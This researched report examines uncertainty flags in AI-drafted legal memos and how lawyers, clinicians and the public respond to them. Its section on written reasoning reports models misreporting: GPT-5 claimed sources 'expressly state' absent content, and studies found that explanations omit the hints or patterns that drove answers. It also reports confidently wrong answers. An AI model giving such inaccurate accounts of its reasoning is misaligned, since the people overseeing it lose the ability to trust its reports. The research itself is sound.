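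Comparing two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many relevant decisions are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking how many marked fish are in the next. Suppose one search on the exclusion clause finds 8 relevant decisions, another finds 10, and 5 appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. The searches found 13 different decisions between them, so about three are probably missing.

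The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both use the same keywords, they will tend to find and miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low.

### Checking an argument step by step

The memo's argument about the unanswered emails has no citation to look up, but a system can divide it into steps:

1. The supplier received two complaints and did not answer.
2. A customer who leaves an invoice unanswered accepts the debt.
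3. A complaint resembles an invoice in the way that matters.
4. The supplier therefore accepted that the oven was defective.

The lawyer can check the supplier's silence in the emails and the rule on invoices in a legal database. The argument is weak where it claims that a complaint resembles an invoice, which the lawyer can't check in any record. A system could help just by putting "no source" beside that step, because the lawyer would see that it is a comparison made in the memo rather than a report of the law.

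The clearest tests of whether models can find a faulty step in an argument come from mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Chujie Zheng and colleagues had experts mark the first wrong step, if there was one, in 3,400 worked solutions. Each model received a score out of 100 that combined how well it found the errors and how well it accepted the sound solutions. GPT-4o scored 62, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 88. Newer models may well do better, but the results may not carry over to law, because mathematicians agree on whether a step is valid far more often than lawyers agree on whether two cases are alike.

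Tests of AI models in law have mostly examined how well they write arguments, rather than how well they check them. Molfetta and colleagues cite one such test, *CourtReasoner* (2025), in which most of the court-style analyses that models wrote contained invalid reasoning or irrelevant citations. To test how well models check arguments, researchers would need memos in which lawyers had marked both the weak steps and the sound ones, and the lawyers would have to agree on the marks.

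Even with a perfect step checker, the bakery's lawyer could not always know which side is right. On a contested point, every step of an argument can be acceptable, as in the opposing answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected, yet a court can still reject the conclusion.

### Does self-criticism find real weaknesses?

A lawyer who asks a system to criticise its own memo will nearly always get some criticism, so the criticism helps her only if it targets weak points more often than sound ones. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having GPT-4 review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, because the reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

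Verma found a similar problem in legal citations when he made the instructions stricter. He told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. Every model then caught more of the wrong pages but also rejected more of the good citations.

The stricter prompt added many more false alarms with some models than with others. Suppose a legal document has 100 citations, ten of which give the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-4.1 would catch about four of the ten errors under the ordinary prompt and wrongly flag ten of the other 90 citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch seven and wrongly flag 20. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch four errors and wrongly flag four citations under the ordinary prompt, and both numbers would rise to five with the stricter one. A firm can run the same comparison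 on its own documents by planting a few errors and counting the correct and false flags.

A model's criticism can be more useful when a person filters it. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code and tested it on programs in which people had planted bugs. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that were not there. Reviewers who worked with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A lawyer reviewing criticisms of a memo has a harder job, because she cannot run a legal argument like code to see whether it fails.

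Asking a system for the strongest counter-argument has the same drawback as asking it for criticism, because it will usually supply what was requested. Demir cites a 2025 study in which researchers told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, and most of the models produced one anyway. Getting a counter-argument is therefore not evidence that the original argument is weak.

The lawyer can still use a counter-argument that gives her something to check. If the system replies that the supplier may have been silent because an engineer was investigating the complaint, she can ask for the service records. A reply that "a court might take a different view" doesn't help her, because it is true of almost any argument.

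### Does a second opinion help?

Demir tested a system that accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when the decision model pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent every disagreement to a person. On 3,720 of the altered and unaltered items, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. The share of items that went to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Using pplx-decider added about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

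Per 1,000 questions, the agreement check prevented 90 wrong citations and caused 97 unnecessary reviews. The check is worth using if a wrong citation does at least 8% more harm than an unnecessary review, and for most lawyers a wrong citation does far more harm. But this result depends on how often the search misses the correct holding. If the search usually found it, the check would prevent fewer wrong citations and still cause unnecessary reviews.

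Agreement between many models can look more reassuring than it should. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on 3,396 claims, and at least one model was right on all but eight. But a user does not know which model to believe. At least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote would have been right on about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash alone was right on 97%, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it in building the test.

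The models also tended to fail on the same claims, and all seven failed on eight of them. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all seven failing on even one claim would have been less than 1 in 10,000, given their individual error rates. Some of the eight claims may have been mislabeled, but the models may also share some misconceptions. Disagreement between models is therefore a stronger reason to check a claim than agreement is to skip it.

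A lawyer comparing two analyses of an argument should check their reasons as well as their conclusions. Suppose two systems both conclude that a supplier accepted that its oven was defective. One system's reason is that the supplier ignored emails about the oven, and the other's is that the supplier sent a free replacement part. Only the replacement part is good evidence, and the lawyer would need to confirm that the supplier sent it.

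### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Many systems print their reasoning, and a lawyer may assume that it shows how the system reached its answer. For about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted in Verma's test, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there, so its explanation did not accurately show why it accepted the citation.

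An explanation can also leave out the real cause of an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

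A model's memory of famous cases can be a hidden cause of this kind in legal answers. Demir showed models only a case's citation, without the passage that discussed it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the right holding 74% of the time. Gemini could also answer from the passage without recognising the case, since replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered its accuracy only from 89% to 86%. When Gemini has both the passage and its memory, an explanation that discusses only the passage does not show which one it used.

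A lawyer can judge a system's printed argument on its merits even if that argument did not produce the answer, just as a judge can assess a brief without knowing how its author came to believe it. But the absence of stated doubt in the printed reasoning is not evidence that the system had no uncertainty.

A log of the system's actions is better evidence of what it did, because ordinary software records each action as it happens. The logs that Liu and colleagues kept show each search, each opinion the system opened and the words it looked for, though they cannot show that the system understood what it opened. If the bakery's memo cites a case that the system never opened, the lawyer should read that case first.

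## How do readers respond to different kinds of flag?

A flag helps the bakery only if it changes what the lawyer does. Suppose the memo says, "It's not clear, but it seems that the clause does not bar recovery of lost profits." She may not notice the hedge. If she does, she may trust the sentence less, read the court decisions, change her advice, or do none of these. Even if she changes her advice, it may not improve. Researchers who report that a flag "works" have often measured only one of these responses. For many of their experiments, they recruited members of the public online, which makes it possible to compare several forms of flag on the same questions.

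### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any sources. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers, with links, from what they believed was an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

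One of the AI groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The software placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
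|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Reported using their own web search | 93% | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| Right overall | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

The last row comes from a separate statistical estimate, so it is not the average of the two rows above it.

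First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, with nearly all the improvement on questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than these results suggest. On questions the AI got wrong, both groups did much worse than people who had no AI.

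First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group also rated its willingness to use the system again lower, at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the impersonal group. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers".

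Readers also inferred different causes from the two wordings. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the limits of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted (52% against 41%). Courts disagree on the exclusion clause, so the impersonal wording would give the lawyer a better idea of the problem. If a developer chose "I'm not sure" because it had the larger effect, she might go looking for a decision she thinks the AI missed.

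People's own reports of whether they checked an answer can be misleading. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but the software recorded them opening a link for only about a third. Some had apparently read only the titles in the list of links.

### Why less trust may not mean better decisions

The impersonal group's results show that a flag can reduce trust with little benefit. Participants agreed with hedged answers less often than plain ones (71% against 85%) and reported less confidence in the AI. But their overall accuracy was almost the same for both, at 70% and 69%. Hedging raised accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right.

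These two effects nearly cancelled out because half the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose a more accurate system puts an impersonal hedge on 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. If readers reacted as they did in the experiment, they would make about three fewer mistakes on the 20 wrong answers and about nine more on the 80 right ones. The hedge would reduce trust but lead to about six more mistakes overall.

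At those rates, an impersonal hedge improves decisions only if more than 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 30%. Both figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. People might also react less strongly to a hedge from a system they knew to be accurate. Still, the figures show why hedges need to discriminate between wrong and right answers. Hedging a sentence that is probably right can do harm, so a developer has to know how often the hedged sentences are wrong as well as how readers react.

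A study that measured only agreement or trust would have counted the impersonal hedge as a success in reducing reliance.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A more detailed display could direct the reader to the weak part, but it could also distract her. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in the United States. All had a degree and had used language models, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight medical questions like Kim's, and the AI was again wrong on half.

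Each participant saw the same answers in one of four displays. One had no flags, and another showed a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third showed a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The fourth shaded individual words in red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Display | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Right overall |
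|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One percentage for the answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Diagram of the arguments | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these word-level cues reassured readers. If so, three red words in a memo might lead readers to think someone had checked the rest. The shading is also a poor guide to truth, since word probabilities depend partly on phrasing.

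The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without making them more accurate. The diagram also led people to check less. Those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no flags. They also opened fewer links, though the paper's figures for links are inconsistent. One participant saw no need to check because they thought the AI had summarised "all key information".

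Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that readers will study the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. Their figures also allow a more favourable reading, that the diagram mainly saved readers from checking correct answers. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, which matches the overall rate for people with no flags, but on only 16% of those it got right. For people with no flags or with shaded words, search rates did not differ significantly between wrong and right answers.

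Participants chose better which answers to check, but they did not answer more questions correctly. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who described verifying answers carefully got only half of them right. A lawyer who checks an appellate decision is better able to understand it, so flags could help her more than they helped these participants. The experiment can't show whether they would.

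Participants mostly treated a flag as a cue to slow down rather than a measurement. One wrote that "at around 50%, I had to really dig", and another double-checked when there were many red words. They combined the flags with other reasons for doubt, such as a broken link or a difficult question. Some complained that they did not know where the percentages came from, or that they did not match the quality of the answers. These complaints were reasonable, because the researchers used the model's own estimates without testing their calibration.

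A reader who uses a percentage only as a cue may treat 60% and 50% alike. This does little harm when she is deciding whether to open a source, but it matters a great deal for the bakery's settlement, where suing is better than accepting the supplier's offer only if the chance of winning is above 55%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of each display's design. The shading came from word probabilities, while the model stated the other percentages itself, and only the diagram included arguments against the main claim. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, because real systems would have them too. A plainer diagram or better shading might give different results.

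### Choosing what to check in a long answer

The medical answers were short enough to read in full, but a ten-page memo could contain dozens of doubtful statements, and the lawyer would have to choose among them. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *U-Lens* that most flags fall short because "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". They say the reader still has to work out what the doubt is about, judge how serious it is, and decide what to do.

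In the first part of one study, 12 people read long AI-written texts about a person, a historical event and a scientific topic, marked anything that seemed doubtful and explained why. They marked words, sentences, whole passages and pairs of sentences that were inconsistent with each other. One participant noticed that a text described an observation of an object in 1054 but later said it was "first detected" in 1968, a contradiction that a flag on either date alone would not have shown.

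The readers relied on their own cues. Both very specific details and vague ones made them suspicious. People who knew a little about a topic could spot conflicts with what they knew, while those who knew nothing tended to doubt the whole text. One said it was hard to tell "whether I was actually uncertain about this part". So without help, a client reading the bakery's memo might distrust the exact delivery date, which the lawyer has verified, and accept the smoothly worded sentence about the exclusion clause.

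Mei and colleagues built a system called U-Lens to help with all three jobs. It groups doubtful material into items to inspect, ranks them by priority, and gives each one context and a choice of responses. In the bakery's memo, an item might be the comparison between invoices and complaints, with a note that no source supports it and the options of finding a source or deleting the argument.

Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a simpler display of confidence cues to check long texts before passing them on, with a limit on how much they could check. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. Because both displays contained flags, the comparison shows the value of organising flags, but not how either display compares with unmarked text. The study was also small, and the people who designed U-Lens ran it.

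### What readers infer from wording and length

When an answer has no flag, readers still judge how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared those judgments with the models' internal confidence. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from trivia and exams in many subjects, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

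The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. If the model gives its answer about the limitation period a 50% chance of being right and the lawyer gives it 90%, the gap for that answer is 40 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the readers' confidence does.

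Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The explanations left out some of what the models' probabilities could have told readers. The overestimate may be a different size in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions.

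In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths, opening with low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A lawyer might put more faith in three paragraphs on the exclusion clause than in one, even if the other two only repeat the first. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance or increased it.

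The opening words also affected readers' confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. These hedges could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones because the models' probabilities carried some information about accuracy, whereas Kim's hedges were random. Readers became better at judging whether the AI was right, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether they would then check the doubtful answers.

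### Hedges in other languages

A hedge that works in English may have less effect in another language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

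This design measures whether people intend to check. Participants saw almost nothing but the hedge, so they could hardly miss it, and they never saw an answer they could judge for themselves.

Participants relied on strongly worded openings, such as "It's definitely", 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The same bilingual speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness or habit. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, it also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of the expressions it used were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

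Rathi and colleagues combined the readers' behaviour with the models' errors by multiplying two rates:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That was true by design here, but someone reading a complete answer might notice a mistake. The error rates also come from exam questions, whereas the participants saw geography questions.

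The authors also note that people rely on plain statements, like those in the bakery's first memo, even more than on strongly worded ones. A firm that tests hedges on English-speaking clients would have to test them again before translating its memos into Japanese.

### Acting on legal advice from a model

Of these researchers, only Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) used legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, they asked people in the UK about 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o and a lawyer had each written a paragraph of advice on every problem, with a different lawyer for each area of law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they "would feel confident acting on the advice".

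People who did not know who had written the advice rated ChatGPT's 7.2 on average and the lawyers' 6.7. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller difference in the same direction, 7.1 against 6.8. When labels identified the author, the ratings were almost equal, at 7.4 for ChatGPT and 7.3 for the lawyers. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers' and did a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59.

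Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so a high rating could reflect good judgment or misplaced trust. In one problem, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence of any colour or material needs no planning permission if it meets certain height limits, unless special rules apply to the property. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who confidently followed ChatGPT's advice could have given up a fence he was entitled to build.

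The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's confident tone may have helped, since lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument. Their examples do not fully fit this explanation. When asked about a landlord who had orally agreed to a dog despite a "no pets" clause, ChatGPT wrote that the consent "could" change the contract. The lawyer called that "a hard argument to make" and explained why. Both answers were hedged, but only the lawyer's indicated how likely the argument was to succeed. A lay reader may find ChatGPT's vaguer hedge less discouraging.

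Length doesn't explain the preference for ChatGPT's advice, which averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170. Steyvers and colleagues' results would suggest that people prefer the longer text. But ChatGPT's language was harder to read, and participants may have taken complexity for expertise. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by giving people the same legal advice with and without hedges.

### Short tasks and small stakes

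The participants in these experiments had little reason to worry about a wrong answer, because nobody lost money or a client by trusting the AI. Kim and colleagues paid $5 for about 20 minutes' work, and Villavicencio and colleagues paid $12 an hour. Someone with real symptoms might check more carefully than someone answering a stranger's medical question, or might be too frightened to weigh the evidence well.

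The results also come from fairly attentive readers. Kim and colleagues excluded 38% of the people who finished their experiment, partly for failing checks on attention and speed, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 30% for failing screening or attention checks. Busy readers who skim are probably more likely to miss a flag, but none of these experiments separately measured whether readers noticed the flags.

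Participants in the two medical experiments had to choose yes or no, but the bakery's lawyer can also ask the bakery for records, tell it that the question is open, or remove the argument about the unanswered emails. Her duty to her client and the risk of a penalty for a bad filing give her a stronger motive to check than any participant had, but she may be reading the memo an hour before a deadline, with several other clients waiting.

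## Do practitioners notice and act on flags?

Suppose the memo flags the exclusion clause with the words "appellate courts disagree", and the lawyer still tells the bakery that the clause does not bar recovery. She may have missed the flag, seen it but had no time to read the decisions, or read them and concluded that her trial judge will follow the court that allows lost profits. Her letter could be the same in all three cases, but she would have good grounds for it only in the third.

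Experiments on professionals rarely separate these explanations. Most of these experiments are in medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis to see whether following the AI was a good idea.

### Adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice

A doctor's accuracy with an AI system doesn't show how she used it. If she and the system agree from the start, its advice has little chance to change her mind. Researchers therefore look at cases where one of them was right and the other wrong, and calculate two rates:

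adoption rate = times she switched to the system's correct answer / times she was wrong and the system was right

resistance rate = times she kept her correct answer / times she was right and the system was wrong

The technical names are "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers and cited passages from CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own.

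In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association, to judge whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant. The researchers controlled whether the AI's advice was correct.

| | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
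|---|---|---|
| 46 physicians, all cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 65% (31 of 48) |
| Same physicians, at least one citation seemed to support the AI | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| Same physicians, no citation seemed to support the AI | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| 223 dermatologists, all cases | 10% (139 of 1,384) | 86% (487 of 569) |

With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about 1%, because they hardly ever changed their minds.

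A supporting citation gives the reader a reason to check less, but the lack of one can work as a flag, and the physicians treated it that way. When no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, they resisted nearly all the wrong advice but also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice.

Citations were a sensible guide, because CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters found at least one supporting passage and on 66% when they did not. But some passages seemed to support a wrong answer, and in 15 of 23 such cases the physician gave up a correct one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians could not reliably tell a passage that proved the answer from one that only covered the right disease or drug. The bakery's lawyer could make the same mistake if the memo cited a real decision about late delivery beside its sentence on lost profits.

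These figures do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after they saw CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or show any group the answers without them. The resistance rate for supported answers is based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%.

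Physicians may also have changed some answers because they saw the question a second time. They abandoned 23 correct answers, 17 of them in cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer.

The physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed 61 chances to correct an error and abandoned 17 correct answers after wrong advice. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied it every time would have scored 87.5%. The imbalance was much greater among the dermatologists, who missed 1,245 such chances and abandoned 82 correct answers.

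These totals give every error the same weight, but a missed melanoma can do far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. The physicians also got no feedback that would have helped them learn how accurate CORA was. Still, a developer who assumed that professionals always trust AI too much might add warnings that make professionals reject even more good advice.

### Experience and confidence

The two studies differed in their tasks, systems and participants, so they can't show why one group adopted so much more advice than the other. One possible reason is that CORA gave the physicians something to read. A doctor can learn from a guideline passage why she was wrong. If she sees only "malignant", she has to choose between her judgment and the system's.

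Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, while those more inclined to trust technology in general relied on it more. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, cites earlier work in which experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they felt sure of their own decisions, while less experienced clinicians were more likely to accept advice that contradicted them. Many of the clinicians interviewed wanted AI to confirm a decision they had already made. If lawyers use it the same way, a flag may reach them after they have made up their minds.

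Wrong AI advice can be more dangerous when the practitioner is inexperienced. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to review four real cases each, two of them with AI support. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right in none of their four decisions, and fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. Because this comparison rests on only ten decisions, the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

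The clinicians were highly confident whether the AI was right or wrong. The software calculated a probability for each behaviour it labelled but did not display the numbers. Users could move a slider to make the labelling stricter, which sometimes changed the suggested diagnosis. A clinician might have discovered that a diagnosis was borderline by trying different settings, but otherwise had no such warning.

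AI support can make clinicians more confident even when the AI is fictitious. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the average confidence of primary care physicians and medical students rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale with the supposed AI's help. A law firm therefore shouldn't judge its flags by asking lawyers whether they feel more confident in their work.

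### Showing clinicians the model's confidence

Some clinicians complain that AI tools don't express doubt. A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Adding a numerical estimate of uncertainty may help if it is relevant to the clinician's question.

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 clinicians, mostly dermatologists, to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. When the AI displayed a probability for each diagnosis, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not improve when the AI displayed only the probability that the lesion was malignant. Clinicians could use that figure to judge how worried to be, but it was little help in choosing between two benign conditions. Similarly, the bakery's lawyer would learn more from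 separate probabilities for winning on liability and for recovering lost profits than from "60% confident" at the top of the memo.

When Tschandl and colleagues altered the AI's output to favour an incorrect diagnosis, the false probabilities misled clinicians at every level of experience. The displays in this experiment were useful because the model was usually accurate, and the same numbers from a poor model would have done harm.

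A system can also display its general track record. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on strep throat in which clinicians who saw the AI's performance figures trusted it slightly less than they trusted a familiar clinical score (4.65 against 4.95). Greater agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust and more testing, so even clinicians who followed its advice may have wanted confirmation. Because the AI was always correct, the experiment could not show whether the figures helped clinicians resist bad advice.

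In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits, such as better accuracy or output that was easier to interpret. Twenty-two reported that some formats added mental work or led to overreliance, so at least seven studies found both benefits and harms. The review groups confidence scores with heatmaps and worked examples, so we can't tell how often confidence scores helped on their own. The studies also used very different tasks and measures, so the counts are not success rates.

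### Asking doctors to judge the system

A hospital could leave out the AI's confidence and ask doctors to decide whether to trust the AI. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a quasi-experiment that tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 case histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

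The prompt did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who had to judge the list were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was designed to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The physicians correctly judged whether the list contained the right diagnosis in 61.5% of cases, not far above the 50% they would have reached by guessing. Most of their mistakes came from trusting the list too much. They identified 87% of the lists that contained the right diagnosis but only 36% of those that didn't.

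Physicians made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. Judging the list correctly may not have caused the improvement, because a physician who can diagnose the patient can also see whether the diagnosis is on the list. The prompt gave no new information to physicians who could not make the diagnosis. "Check whether this is reliable" would help the bakery's lawyer just as little unless the memo also pointed to something she could check, such as a missing decision or a conflict between courts.

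### What happens to repeated warnings

A half-hour experiment can't show how a practitioner will respond to her thousandth flag. Hospitals have much longer experience with software that interrupts doctors to warn them that a drug they are about to prescribe might be unsafe. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on these alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. The researchers attributed much of this to "alert fatigue", in which frequent irrelevant warnings make people less responsive even to important ones.

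Clinicians often have good reason to override an alert, but this varies by type of alert. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians in outpatient practices had overridden about 53% of more than 157,000 medication alerts. Reviewers of a sample judged about half the overrides appropriate. They approved of 92% of overrides for allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug safely before. They approved of only 12% for alerts about kidney function, which matters because patients with poor kidney function can need a lower dose.

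A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues used records from 112 primary care clinicians to examine why clinicians do not accept reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But their total workload did not predict acceptance, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

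These results suggest that how software presents warnings may matter more than how long people have used it. If every new draft of the bakery's memo flags the delivery date that the lawyer checked last week, she may stop reading the flags before she reaches the one on the exclusion clause. The system could record her check and flag the date again only if the date or its source changes. Strong and colleagues also found reports that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' reviewing work.

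Drug alerts are an imperfect comparison for uncertainty flags in legal memos, because they warn against a doctor's own decision rather than mark doubt about text the system wrote. A lawyer may find it easier to accept doubt about the system's work than about her own. But she can also ignore a flag in the margin without clicking anything, whereas software can require a doctor to dismiss an alert before continuing.

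### What is known about lawyers

No published experiment appears to have shown lawyers uncertainty flags and measured what they did next. Experiments on the public, including those with legal questions, can't show how lawyers would act because most participants could not assess a court decision as a lawyer would.

Trials of legal work with AI have mostly used law students and measured speed and quality. In a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool called Vincent AI that searches for sources, or without AI. Both tools generally made the work better and faster. But students left some of o1-preview's invented material in their finished work. Students who used Vincent AI made about as many such errors as those who worked without AI. The trial shows that students missed some errors, but not how many they caught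 or whether flags would have helped them catch more.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. More than half (52.6%) said they only "sometimes" checked AI output against other sources. Students who had seen fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

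The researchers suggest that students start checking after an AI misleads them. The reverse is also possible, because students who check more citations will discover more fakes. The survey used a convenience sample and self-reported answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, members of the public said they had relied on their own reading of linked sources about twice as often as they opened a link, and law students may exaggerate too.

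Not all the students were careful, even though about 82% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings. 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. They also could not safely use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide what to check. John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 contract problems and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI answered 19 of the problems wrongly with a score of 9 or 10. It gave itself a 10 on a question that had become uncertain again after India's Supreme Court recalled an earlier ruling.

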